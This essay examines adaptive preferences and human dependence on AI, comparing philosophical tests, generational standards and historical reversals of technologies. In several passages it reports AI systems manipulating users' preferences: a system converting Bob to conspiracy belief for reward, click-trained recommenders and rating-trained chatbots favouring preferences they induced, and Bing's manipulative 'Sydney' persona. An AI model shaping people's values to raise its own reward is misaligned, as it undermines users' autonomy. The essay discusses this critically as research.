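Pettigrew has since proposed his own test in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), based on how the unjust pressure works. One person becomes extremely unselfish because her family punished her whenever she wanted something for herself, which left her little room to decide what to want. Another agrees to risky surgery because everything he has read, watched and learned at school has taught him that a life without work is worthless. He has some room to decide but no access to other ways of thinking.

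Pettigrew contrasts these people with Holt, who never wanted children but has one under pressure from a partner and an unjust society. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees parenthood. Games that once seemed dull, for example, become a way of growing close. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew considers this consent fully effective, because the new preference came from paying attention to parenthood itself.

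This also explains why the activist's preference seems to be his own, since he came to value collective work by doing it. But people pay most attention to whatever they live with, so a programmer who has used AI every day for two years has attended closely to working with it and hardly at all to working without it. That attention can give him good reasons to like working with AI, but he would need recent experience of both to compare them.

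### Whether it is bad for her

Some philosophers judge a preference by its content, regardless of how it formed. Malnutrition is plainly bad for a woman who goes hungry, and a doctor can measure it without knowing how her preferences formed. When a preference formed decades ago, harm may be the only thing anyone can still check. Khader's definition of adaptive preferences also requires that they conflict with the person's flourishing, though she adds conditions about their history.

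Enoch gives two good reasons why harm can't be the only test. First, somebody could use unjust means to replace a bad preference with a good one. If a government secretly drugged smokers to stop them wanting cigarettes, the change would be good for their lungs, but the new preference would hardly be theirs. Second, a harmful preference can be a person's own. A woman might give up her food out of pure love, in a society where nobody expects it of her.

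Pettigrew makes a similar point with Virginia Woolf's "Angel in the House", who takes the leg when there is chicken and sits in the draught when there is one. Her selflessness is troubling because of how she acquired it. If a man in a fairly equal society had reached the same outlook through reflection, people would find him strange but almost admirable.

It is therefore hard to tell from harm whether somebody has adapted, but harm is a good guide to whether the adaptation matters. If a man's only confidant is a chatbot and he is getting steadily more miserable, his friends have a reason to help him, regardless of how he came to accept the situation.

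### The case against looking for adaptation

In *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), Donald Bruckner argues that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. His test for whether a preference is worth pursuing is the person's own appraisal of it. This view largely fits common sense. A widower who comes to enjoy living alone isn't deceiving himself, and everybody's options are limited in some way. Pettigrew notes that if people could freely interfere with any choice that came from an adaptive preference, very few choices would be safe from interference. But Bruckner's test has the same weakness as Christman's, because whatever shaped a person's preference may also have shaped her appraisal of it.

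The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has warned that the idea of adaptive preferences can harm people whose word it calls into question. Many disabled people say that their disability doesn't make their lives worse. An observer who replies that they have merely adapted usually assumes that disability is bad, which is the claim they dispute. A critic of how teenagers use chatbots therefore needs evidence of adaptation other than the teenagers' disagreement.

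Dale Dorsey goes further. He takes no position on whether the standard examples are troubling, but argues that if they are, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. This seems right about the woman who goes hungry. If she had been born with no interest in food, she would be just as malnourished and need help just as much.

So a critic who shows that users have adapted to AI hasn't yet shown that anything is wrong. But adaptation can still be a reason to distrust evidence. Holton's point about people who come to want whatever they get applies here. If residents would have been just as content with officers, their contentment with the software gives the council no reason to prefer it.

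This also limits what a council may do with a finding of adaptation. Enoch distinguishes whether a choice reflects a person's own values from whether she gets the last word. Even someone whose preference grew out of injustice has a claim to the last word, and taking away the best of her bad options can make things worse. An expert who proved that the residents had adapted would have a reason to tell them so and to improve their options, but wouldn't gain the right to overrule their vote.

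### Tests for dependence on AI

AI researchers have proposed their own tests. For example, *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* proposes a test for preference inversion. A person meets it only if she prefers to delegate, can't do the task unaided, and discounts or denies the loss.

The great advantage of this test is that researchers can measure most of it. They can ask a programmer to predict how well he would do without AI, then take it away and compare. The weak point is the word "discounts". If he does badly without AI, accepts the result and says the skill isn't worth much any more, he may have recognised the trade accurately or he may be discounting the loss. A researcher can check his beliefs about what he can do, but she can't say he undervalues the skill without her own view of its worth. The test works best if "discounts or denies" covers only mistakes about the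 facts.

Margondai and colleagues also predict that unaided performance holds up fairly well as people delegate more to AI, until they pass a threshold. Performance then drops sharply, and their reluctance to stop using AI rises disproportionately. Nobody has tested this. The prediction would be false if unaided performance fell linearly as people delegated more.

Researchers would have to follow individuals to find out whether skill declines gradually or drops suddenly at a threshold, because averages can hide the difference. Five officers might each score 90 without AI until their skill suddenly drops to 40, the first after one year, the second after two, and so on. Their average would fall by 10 points every year, from 90 to 40, although no officer declined gradually.

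Even a clear threshold wouldn't show that anyone had adapted, because an officer who scores 40 has a good practical reason not to work unaided. It would be more suspicious if officers began to criticize the old methods just after their own scores dropped, without learning anything new about those methods.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues take a more relaxed view of lost skills. In their view, someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars isn't disempowered, because he doesn't need the old skill to perceive the world accurately, judge what he values or act on his values.

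They illustrate how each of these can go wrong with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might persuade him that the forest is only degraded scrub. It might leave him with the right facts but press him into caring less about the forest than he really does. Or he might be short of time and have AI write his public comment, which then fails to express his view. He can be disempowered in this last way even if he still has the skill to write the comment himself.

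This is a sensible way to decide which losses to worry about, but it helps less with adaptation because it requires knowing a person's real values. If years of using software have changed what residents value, their judgements will match their new values. To call those judgements inauthentic, a researcher would have to show that something was wrong with how the values changed, which requires one of the other tests.

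In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that they can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence how they change. She uses "legitimate" to describe the process of change, much as political philosophers call an election legitimate whoever wins it. One of her examples is a man who is bored by jazz but suspects he is missing something. If he sets out to learn to enjoy it, he is changing his own values, and few people would object.

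Ammann's preliminary account relies on self-determination, which is easier to recognise in the jazz listener than in someone who drifts into dependence. Such a person can freely choose each small step without choosing the outcome. He hasn't been manipulated, but he hasn't controlled the overall change either, and it is unclear how much control he needs for the change to be legitimate.

AI systems should not cause illegitimate change, but she adds that they should not prevent legitimate change either, a concern the other tests leave out. If the planning town keeps retraining its software on the software's own decisions, the residents might never get the chance to develop better standards than the ones they started with.

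### A driver, a programmer and a resident

The tests are easier to compare when applied to particular people. A driver has used satellite navigation on every trip for fifteen years and can't cross her own city without it. She admits this and says she never enjoyed finding her way anyway. A programmer turns down a contract that forbids AI, although the client would pay for every extra hour. He hasn't worked without AI for two years and assumes he still could. A resident of the planning town used to ring an officer about her neighbours' extensions and no longer expects a human to decide on them. She is content, although nobody consulted her about the change.

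The table shows whether each test gives a reason to doubt that the person's preference is genuine. The rows on harm and lost skill instead show whether the test gives a reason to worry about the preference.

| Test | Driver | Programmer | Resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert influence | Yes, if she used to enjoy navigating | Yes, if he dislikes unaided work only because he can't do it | Probably not, if she is just used to it |
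| Rejecting the history | Probably not | Yes, if he resents having lost his skill unawares | Yes, if she resents having had no say |
| Injustice | No | Only if someone wrongly forced AI on him | Only if she had a right to a human decision |
| Little room to decide under unjust pressure | No | Only if refusing AI would have cost him his job | Only if the council wrongly hid the alternatives |
| Harm | Hardly | Only if his work suffers | Only if bad decisions go through |
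| Own appraisal | No | No | No |
| Preference inversion | No, because she admits the loss | Yes, if he has lost the skill and denies it | Doesn't fit, because deciding was never her task |
| Skill needed to perceive, value or act | No | Yes, if he can't tell what his code does | Yes, if she can't tell a bad decision from a good one |
| Illegitimate change | Probably not | Yes, if he had no real chance to turn back | Yes, if the town had no chance to reconsider |

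The driver is the easiest case, although her loss is probably real. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* cites a 2020 study by Dahmani and Bohbot, in which people who had relied more on GPS over their lives had poorer spatial memory when they navigated without it. She still passes almost every test. The doubt comes from her remark that she never enjoyed navigating. If an old friend remembers her planning holidays with maps all over the floor, she has probably rewritten her past to suit what she can do now. Her preference would then be adaptive on Colburn's test, but the loss would still be harmless on Sharma and colleagues' test. Both can be true, because people can deceive themselves about things that don't matter much.

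The tests give different results for the programmer mainly because nobody knows what he can still do without AI. He could predict how well he would work without it, then try it for a day. If he does as well as he expected, his isn't a case of preference inversion, and he may simply find unaided work dull. If he does much worse and explains the result away, he meets all three conditions. If he accepts the result and still turns down the contract, he may be delegating rationally.

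A client could go further and pay him to work without AI for a few months before offering the contract again. Margondai and colleagues expect people to relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it, so he might recover enough skill to make a fair comparison. If he still refused, there would be little reason left to doubt him. But he would have to agree to the trial first, and the programmers who most needed one might be the least willing.

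The tests diverge most in the resident's case. By her own appraisal, things should be left alone. On Enoch's test, the answer depends on whether she was entitled to have a person decide. The council can find out much of what is relevant by asking independent planners to check a sample of the software's decisions, including the one about the corner plot that floods, and then asking her whether she still approves after seeing the results.

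The council could also bring officers back in half the town for a year, and then swap the halves. If residents preferred whichever arrangement they had used most recently, their preferences would be adapting to their circumstances, and the council couldn't treat them as evidence for either the software or the officers. If most people in each half preferred the same arrangement after living with both, it would be reasonable to call this endorsement. But no trial could establish whether residents have a right to a human decision. People who agreed on every fact about the town might still disagree about that right, and therefore about whether Enoch's test casts doubt on her preference.

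All these tests are harder to apply to her neighbour, who was born after the officers had gone. He never wanted an officer, so he hasn't given up a preference or talked himself out of one. He learned what to expect from a council by growing up there. Suppose he tries both arrangements, studies the old files and still prefers the software, while his grandmother, equally well informed, insists until her death that a person should read every application. Both would pass the tests and still disagree about whether the town had lost anything.

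## Should the earlier or the later generation's standard decide?

The neighbour and his grandmother disagree because each of them judges the planning office by a standard learned while growing up.

Asking more people won't settle the matter. Suppose, for example, people who grew up with little delegation to AI rate that arrangement 8 out of 10 and heavy delegation 5, while people who grew up with heavy delegation rate it 8 and little delegation 5.

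| | Rating of little delegation | Rating of heavy delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Grew up with little | 8 | 5 |
| Grew up with heavy | 5 | 8 |

The next generation will rate the town 8 whether the council keeps the officers or hands their work to software, so a later survey will support whichever choice the council made. Averaging the two groups' ratings doesn't help either, because both arrangements get 6.5.

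*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a similar result from a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. The researchers offered everyone six combinations of reliability and price. Among customers with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose what they had, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% chose what they had and 5.8% chose the reliable service. It is unlikely that the power company happened to give most people what suited them, though some of these choices may have been sensible, since a household used to power cuts may already own a generator.

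### Weighing past and present values

The same problem can arise within one person's life. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines Aneri, who must choose between joining the police and working as a conservation officer. With her current values, she would find police work frustrating because it leaves little room for self-direction. But the job would probably lead her to value conformity more, and it would then suit her very slightly better than conservation work suits her now.

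Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves and to choose the option with the highest weighted average of their values. In the town, let w be the weight given to people who grew up with little delegation. Then

little delegation scores 8w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 3w, and

heavy delegation scores 5w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 3w.

Little delegation wins if w is more than one half, so the disagreement about delegation is now about the value of w. Pettigrew thinks rationality puts few limits on such weights, and that the limits he does find are closer to moral ones. He suggests giving more weight to selves more closely connected to one's present self, for instance through shared memories, shared values or a sacrifice one of them made for the other. But shared values are an awkward guide here, because a town that gives most weight to people who share its present values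 will usually approve of its present arrangements.

The result of weighting generations equally depends on how far back the count goes, even though equal weights sound fairer. With one generation of each kind, the two arrangements tie. If every generation before computers gets a vote, the officers win easily. Pettigrew also denies that rationality requires equal weights, because they could leave a person alienated from her own decisions. A town's residents might likewise feel alienated from its decisions if centuries of earlier generations had an equal say in them.

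Some philosophers would give past preferences no weight. Richard Brandt thought it strange for a person to decide partly on the basis of what he wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies with the case of Roshni, who is leaning slightly against going to university. Her late grandmother worked long hours to pay for Roshni's mother's schooling, and later put her painting and country walks on hold to teach Roshni. The grandmother wanted Roshni to go, and Roshni decides to go partly for that reason. Pettigrew considers this a sound reason because it is reasonable to want to benefit someone who made sacrifices for you. He thinks one can benefit the dead by bringing about what they valued throughout their lives, although he admits this is controversial.

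Roshni was nearly undecided at first. Suppose the later residents were too, and rated heavy delegation 6.8 and little delegation 6.6, while the earlier residents still rated them 5 and 8. The officers would then win if the earlier residents' ratings had a weight of just over 6%. With the original ratings, that weight would have to be more than half. Respect for earlier generations can reasonably break a near tie, but it is much harder to justify letting them overrule people who strongly disagree.

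### Reversing the question

Bostrom and Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state. They were writing about genetic enhancement of intelligence. Many people think making everyone cleverer would have bad consequences overall, even if the method were medically safe. Bostrom and Ord ask these people whether it would be good to make everyone less clever. If they object to that too, they need to explain why the present level happens to be about right. In a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Reversal test*, Bostrom and Ord argue that when a quantity can take many values, only a few are better than their neighbours, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present value were one of them. People can sometimes explain why the present level is about right, and the test only requires them to try.

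In the planning town, where the system decides 80 of every 100 applications, the council could ask residents whether 60 would be better and then whether 100 would be. If they say no to both, they should explain why 80 is better than either. They could reasonably answer that the other 20 are the difficult ones, but not that the town has always done it this way. The grandmother has to defend the figure of 20 she grew up with in the same way. Because the reversal test applies equally to both generations' standards, it can't settle which one should decide.

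The invented ratings fit a simple rule. If D is the number of applications in every hundred that the system decides, and B is the number a person is used to, then

rating = 8 − 0.05 × |D − B|.

By this rule, everyone prefers the number they are used to. People may also have arranged their lives around that number. If local builders have spent twenty years learning what the software accepts, changing the number in either direction really would make things worse, at least for a while.

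Opponents of a change can also point to its risks and the burden of the transition. According to Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), a philosophy blog, people tend to exaggerate such burdens, and Bostrom and Ord added the double reversal test to address this. In this test, people imagine that part of the change happens by itself. Suppose a wave of retirements is about to push the system's share from 80 to 100, and the council recruits new officers to hold it at 80. The retired officers then unexpectedly return, so the share will fall to 60 unless the council dismisses the recruits. If residents would rather keep the recruits, they have some reason to want more officers today, even if nobody is about to retire.

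The test gives no argument against residents who would dismiss the recruits. They may just have different values from the grandmother, which isn't a mistake. Bostrom and Ord make a similar point about an experiment in which students got either a mug or a chocolate bar and could swap it for the other. About 90% kept what they had. The students may have grown fond of their gifts, which wouldn't be irrational. Bostrom and Ord add that an ethical judgement should be more than a report of what one likes, so the neighbour's fondness for the software doesn't settle what the town should do.

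### People who have lived in both

John Stuart Mill thought the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who know both. By analogy, the town could ask residents who have lived with both the officers and the software, because they at least know what they are comparing.

However, their standards may have moved too. Suppose the council switches overnight from 20 applications in every hundred to 80. As in the earlier model, people's sense of what is normal closes a quarter of the gap each year, and they rate both arrangements by the rule above.

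| Years since the switch | Feels normal | Rating of officers | Rating of software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 35 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 46 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 55 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 77 | 5.2 | 7.8 |

These experienced judges still favour the officers after two years but favour the software after three, although they have learned nothing new about either. A council could therefore get the answer it wanted by choosing when to ask. The residents who most disliked the software may also have moved away before the council asks, and those who remember the officers fondly may partly be nostalgic for their own youth.

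Later approval isn't a good guide even when people remember the past accurately. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who wants a child but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. But if she doesn't wait, she will most likely love that child so much that she would not exchange it for any other. She would then be glad she hadn't waited, yet it seems clear that she should wait. A generation may be glad of the decisions that shaped its way of life for much the same reason, so its gladness is weak evidence that those decisions were good.

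### An AI system that can change its judges

The problem gets worse if the AI system itself can influence what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the usual model, a fixed function scores each action in a sequence, and the AI system aims for the highest total. Carroll and colleagues let the scores depend on the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let the system's actions change that state. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best by every standard the person could come to have.

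In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first, so showing him one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores +100. Over three steps, a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur gains a net 100 points by converting him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose reactions should count. To see how the rules differ, suppose people used to heavy delegation are slightly easier to please and rate it 9 instead of 8. An AI system can leave the town with little delegation for ten years or expand delegation at once. If it expands delegation, residents judge by their old standard for the first year and by the new one for the other nine. For the table, assume also that their standard wouldn't have changed without the AI.

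| Rule | What counts | Leave alone | Expand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each year's own standard | 80 | 86 | Expand |
| Final reward | The standard people end up with | 80 | 90 | Expand |
| Initial reward | The standard people start with | 80 | 50 | Leave alone |
| Natural shifts | The standard people would have had without the AI | 80 | 50 | Leave alone |
| Constrained real-time | Each year's standard, which the AI may not alter | 80 | Forbidden | Leave alone |
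| Myopic | The coming year only | 8 | 5 | Leave alone |
| Privileged, earlier standard | One standard that the designer picks | 80 | 50 | Leave alone |
| Privileged, later standard | One standard that the designer picks | 50 | 90 | Expand |
| ParetoUD | Every standard must find it at least as good as inaction | 80 (earlier standard) | 50 (earlier standard) | Leave alone |

If the later residents rated heavy delegation 8 instead of 9, expanding would score only 77 under real-time reward, and the system would leave the town alone. The outcome under this rule therefore depends on which residents would be easier to please. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time follow something like real-time reward. They liken the usual method of training chatbots on human ratings to final reward, because people rate the answers afterwards. These training methods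 tend to favour the later standard.

The rules that leave the town alone may look safer partly because the town started with little delegation. If the ten years had begun with heavy delegation, initial reward would have protected it. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in", and warn that asking people again from time to time may not undo it, because people may ask to stay as they are. Following someone's first wishes can also backfire. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet. An AI assistant could encourage him to become one, and he would then hate being one.

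Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, permits an AI to influence people only if the result is at least as good, by every standard they could come to have, as what would have happened had the AI done nothing. This protects both generations, but where they disagree as much as the neighbour and his grandmother do, it may permit nothing. It also favours inaction, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. Inaction is hard to define in a town that already depends on AI, since nobody would decide the applications if the system stopped.

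They conclude that all eight rules either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They also point out that changing the story in an example while keeping the numbers can reverse our intuition. If Bob were a reluctant pupil and the system were teaching him to read, few people would object to −100 followed by +100. Similarly, the ratings of 8 and 5 could describe a town becoming complacent or outgrowing a prejudice.

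### Standards for a role

Perhaps AI systems shouldn't aim at preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons. Preferences are therefore useful evidence of what people care about but a poor target. For instance, preferences that have adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment are no better informed than the ones they replaced.

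One proposal is that each AI system should meet standards suited to its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant would meet the standards of a good assistant, which under this proposal include admitting uncertainty about what the user wants, leaving hard choices to the user, and letting the user's values develop without manipulation.

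This helps because people who disagree about outcomes can often agree about conduct. The neighbour and his grandmother might both want the software to give reasons, treat similar applications alike, and not promote itself. But they would still disagree about one of the standards under negotiation, whether a person must read every application.

The people negotiating the standards would also all be alive today. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow a system to follow standards that people would hypothetically agree on, and those people could in principle include the dead and the unborn. But somebody would have to guess what the dead and the unborn would accept, and would probably guess by present standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want AI systems to adapt as norms evolve, so in practice the later generation's standard would decide.

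### Progress that looked like decline

Perhaps the later generation's standard should decide. Moral views have changed along with technology before, and some of the changes now look like progress. The philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra calls this technomoral change. John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra have catalogued ways it happens, such as when a technology gives people new options or shifts power from one group to another. A common example is the contraceptive pill, which made it easier to have sex without risking pregnancy and probably helped make people more tolerant of sex outside marriage. If the generation before the pill had been able to fix its standards permanently, it might have prevented much of this change.

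People who call these changes progress are using standards that the changes helped to form. But many women wanted to avoid pregnancy long before the pill existed, and someone could have explained its benefit to a great-grandmother in terms she understood, even if she disapproved of it. This suggests that a fairer way to compare generations is to ask whether a change answers complaints people already had, and whether it causes new ones that both generations would recognise.

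In the planning town, people complained about slow and inconsistent decisions when the officers were in charge, so the software has some advantages even by the grandmother's standard. And if it lets someone build on the corner plot that floods, her grandson will dislike the flooding as much as she does. They probably agree about more than you would guess from their overall ratings. The remaining question is whether it matters in itself that a person decides, and we can't answer that from complaints about waiting times and floods.

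In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* recounts that people had similar fears about the printing press, the calculator and the search engine, and that human ability didn't collapse. Plato may have been right that people who can write things down memorise less. He looks mistaken mainly because literate people wrote the history, and they don't mind memorising less. A reciter who knew thousands of lines of Homer by heart might have minded a great deal.

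Margondai and colleagues reply that AI differs from these technologies in its scope, the commercial incentives behind it, and its ability to model its users.

Their most relevant argument here is about scope. They say that writing took over memory and the calculator took over arithmetic, but both left judgement intact, whereas AI can take over judgement itself. A woman with a poor memory can still judge whether she minds having one. If she has also stopped weighing things up for herself, her approval is weaker evidence. But they probably understate how much writing changed, since written laws and accounts also affected how people reasoned and governed. People also needn't hand over everything that AI can do, and the Americans surveyed about delegation in 2026 seldom wanted to.

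Margondai and colleagues note that nobody designed calculators to keep people calculating for as long as possible, whereas many AI products are built to hold their users' attention. This is a fair criticism of some chatbots, but newspapers and television also depended on attention. The criticism fits planning software less well, because the supplier earns nothing when a resident spends longer planning a loft conversion, though it may profit from making it hard for the council to leave. If a company profits from a taste it has cultivated, that is some reason to discount the taste, whichever generation has it.

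The third difference Margondai and colleagues describe is that a personalised AI system, unlike a book, learns more about its users while they get less practice. They say that no earlier technology of this kind did both. They exempt systems that keep no information about their users, but expect most commercial ones to personalise. A good private secretary does something similar, though, gradually learning how a minister thinks and drafting more and more of his letters. Some ministers have kept thinking for themselves and others presumably haven't. With AI, much depends on what the system uses its knowledge for. A tutoring system that uses what it learns about a pupil to teach her does the opposite of what Margondai and colleagues fear.

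These are good reasons to be suspicious of people's approval of particular products, but weaker reasons to dismiss a whole generation's standards, because those also come from parents, schools, friends and old books.

### A loss that hides itself

Subramanyam Sahoo's *Memetic Capture* gives a broader reason for suspicion. It argues that people notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop mattering, but may not notice when they lose influence over their culture, because culture shapes the wants and values they would have to use to judge the loss.

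AI systems increasingly produce stories and music, select what people see, and take part in the conversations where people work out what they think. If culture drifts as a result, people's standards drift with it, and the drift feels like an ordinary change of taste. Sahoo concludes that boycotts, elections and public consultations aren't enough, because they work only if somebody objects. On this view, the rules must be in place before the drift begins.

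Sahoo defines memetic capture as a process in which AI gradually displaces people from making, choosing and contesting culture, so that culture no longer mainly serves human flourishing and people can no longer recognise the displacement. An example of people noticing the displacement can't refute the concept, because by definition it wouldn't be memetic capture. The claim worth testing is that such displacement makes people less able to notice it. Sahoo doesn't say what evidence would count against this claim, and presents the paper's formal results as proofs of concept rather than empirical claims.

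Few public complaints would be weak evidence for Sahoo's view that the harm is hidden, because they would equally support the view that there is no harm. Suppose AI's influence on culture is equally likely to be harmless, harmful in a way people can tell, or harmful in a way that is hidden. Suppose too that a survey has a 90% chance of finding few complaints if the influence is harmless, 20% if the harm is visible and 90% if it is hidden. If the survey does find few complaints, the probability of visible harm falls from a third to 10%, and the other two probabilities rise to 45% each.

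Complaints are more informative because they count against both of those views. There are many at present, including from the young adults in the Pew survey. Sahoo's own examples also caused public alarm. In 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot drew out a manipulative persona called Sydney, which was widely discussed in newspapers and on social media within weeks. Sahoo's nearest precedent for AI's effect on culture is the recommendation algorithm, which people have complained about for years. If AI conceals cultural loss, it doesn't yet do so very effectively. Sahoo could answer that the concealment will become more effective as older people die, but nobody can check that claim without a date or a threshold.

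Another objection is that people have often condemned the culture that formed them, as abolitionists did in societies that had long taken slavery for granted. A culture contains minorities, foreigners, old books and relatives who disagree, so its members' standards rarely all drift in the same direction. Sahoo partly agrees and recommends cultural diversity as a protection.

To test the claim, researchers would first need a measure of displacement that doesn't depend on whether people mind it. Sahoo's proposed index of human influence on culture might work, although Sahoo concedes that the human baseline for part of it could drift. Researchers could then choose communities with a lot of AI-made culture and communities with little, describe to both a place where AI writes the songs, picks the news and gives the advice, and ask what, if anything, people in that place have lost.

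The claim would gain support if people with more exposure to AI named fewer losses than people with less exposure who knew as much and had held similar views beforehand. The support would be stronger if the more exposed people began to name those losses again after some months away from AI. If the most exposed people named as many losses as everyone else, or more, that would be evidence against the claim.

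A positive result still wouldn't show that the earlier generation was right. People who grew up after the pill probably name fewer losses from it than their great-grandparents would have, and few of them would call this capture. Sahoo needs an account of human flourishing that doesn't simply repeat one generation's standards, and the paper doesn't supply one. Sahoo does acknowledge that a community might legitimately choose a culture made largely by AI. Sahoo says others must then respect that choice while keeping the means to change course, and calls this "a genuine tension without clean resolution".

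## Have societies turned back from technologies they had grown used to?

Sahoo's fear that a loss can keep people from noticing it would be less worrying if societies had often recognised such losses late and undone them, and some have. Smokers in most rich countries now go outside to smoke, the Dutch have taken some of their streets back from cars, and the US Navy again teaches its officers about navigating by the stars. More recently, Sweden has been buying printed schoolbooks, and Australia has tried to keep children under 16 off the big social media platforms.

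These cases count against the pessimists only if the technology had become normal and people could have kept it. It also matters who wanted to turn back. People who were used to the technology may have changed their minds, or people who had never taken it up may have outvoted them. If they were outvoted, the reversal is weak evidence about whether habit destroys the wish to go back.

### Smoke and traffic

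In the 1950s, people smoked in offices, cinemas, aeroplanes and hospitals, and anyone who objected seemed fussy. But even in 1965, only about 42% of American adults smoked, so most people who breathed the smoke at work had no smoking habit to defend.

Many non-smokers disliked the smell of cigarettes without thinking anybody ought to stop, but that slowly changed. Clara Gouin founded the Group Against Smokers' Pollution in Maryland in 1971. In 1981, the epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking women in Japan were more likely to die of lung cancer if their husbands smoked heavily. Cabin crew and waitresses who had never smoked began to speak publicly about cancers they blamed on other people's cigarettes. Ireland banned smoking in workplaces, including pubs, in 2004, and England followed in 2007.

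Non-smokers did most of the campaigning, but Geoffrey Fong and colleagues (2006) found that support for a total ban in pubs rose among Irish smokers from 13% before the ban to 46% after it. Their preferences seem to have adapted to the ban, much as they had once adapted to smoky pubs. For the reason Holton gave, this later approval is weak evidence that the ban was right. But it also means that campaigners didn't have to win over most smokers first, and that the wish to turn back had to last only until the law passed.

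The Dutch case is a better test, because many of the people who wanted fewer cars presumably drove one. In the 1950s and 1960s, Dutch towns widened roads, filled in canals and turned squares into car parks. By the early 1970s, traffic was killing more than 3,000 people a year, over 400 of them children. The journalist Vic Langenhoff, who had lost a daughter, wrote an article headed "Stop de Kindermoord" ("Stop the child murder"). Parents named their campaign after it and blocked streets so that children could play in them.

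The Dutch were also lucky that the oil crisis of 1973 led their government to ban driving on Sundays. For a couple of months, families walked and roller-skated on empty motorways on those days. Adults who had forgotten what a quiet street was like, and children who had never known one, could experience one for a day. In the following years, towns redesigned residential streets to slow cars to walking pace, and in 1977 Groningen stopped drivers from crossing its centre.

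The Dutch now make more than a quarter of their trips by bicycle, and traffic kills about a fifth as many people as it did around 1970, though seat belts and safer cars explain part of the drop. They restricted where cars could go but did not give them up, and they now own more than three times as many as in 1970.

### A spare for GPS

The Navy's reversal was smaller. Officers used to find a ship's position by measuring the height of stars above the horizon with a sextant. According to the Navy's own account in *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), its training programme for university students stopped teaching this method, called celestial navigation, in 2000, and the Naval Academy followed in 2006. They had good reason to stop, since GPS can locate a ship to within feet, while a skilled navigator with a sextant may get within 1.5 miles (Los Angeles Times, 2015).

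The Naval Academy's decision in the late 1990s to cut its full course in celestial navigation caused a stir among the old guard of navigators, according to the news report *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*. The Navy later changed its mind because it began to fear that an enemy could jam GPS signals or attack ships' computers, apparently not because of the navigators' complaints. In Yachting's *U.S. Navy celestial navigation*, one officer explained that computers were great but that "there's no backup".

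The students hadn't been asking for training in celestial navigation either. Michigan Public's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* (2016) describes an instructor asking a class of 20 whether they had ever worked out their position from the stars. Two students hesitantly raised their hands. One student said she had heard of people doing this in the old days but never thought she would.

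The new requirement was three hours in a course on advanced navigation. Ocean Navigator reports that the students learned the theory but not how to use a sextant, although Arneson says that the nearly 600 who join summer cruises get some practical experience. Policy requires proficiency on the Coast Guard's largest ships, but according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, most sextants there get more attention during the annual inventory than from officers on watch.

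So the Navy wanted a backup for GPS but never wanted to stop relying on it. A council could likewise keep a few planning officers in practice in case its software fails, much as pilots practise flying by hand. That would preserve some of the council's ability to go back to working without the software, but residents could remain as content with it as before.

### Schoolbooks in Sweden

Swedish schools took up screens early and thoroughly. Nursery schools had tablets, and the preschool curriculum made teachers responsible for giving every child access to digital tools. *Sweden brings more books, handwriting practice back to its tech-heavy schools* reports that by 2023 politicians and experts were asking whether screens had weakened basic skills. Lotta Edholm, the minister for schools, was one of the biggest critics.

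The critics could point to records showing that Swedish pupils' reading comprehension had declined between 2016 and 2021. A later study by the National Agency for Education, cited in Regeringskansliet's *Regeringen genomför reformer för att förbättra elevers läsförmåga och läsning i skolan* (2026), found that pupils read much less in school in 2021 than in 2011. With test scores, a minister can judge the decline without relying on memories of her own schooldays, unlike Pauly's fisheries scientists, who each used the catches from the start of their own careers as a baseline.

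Sweden's government has gone quite far in moving schools from screens back to books. It set aside 685 million kronor for textbooks in 2023 and 658 million in 2024, decided to keep national tests for the youngest pupils on paper, and dropped a plan for more digital schooling that neuroscientists and paediatricians had criticised, according to its *Government investing in more reading time and less screen time* (2024). By 2026, the textbook grants had passed 2.1 billion kronor, or about $200 million, and preschools no longer had to use digital tools, MyJoyOnline reports.

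Swedish schools still use screens, though. At one secondary school in Malmö, every pupil has a laptop, but the school encourages them to use it less when a teacher hasn't asked them to, according to Thanh Niên's *Nhiều nước cấm điện thoại*. Savage (2026) reports in *Back to books* that opponents among technology companies, educators and computer scientists warn that the policy could harm pupils' job prospects and the Swedish economy.

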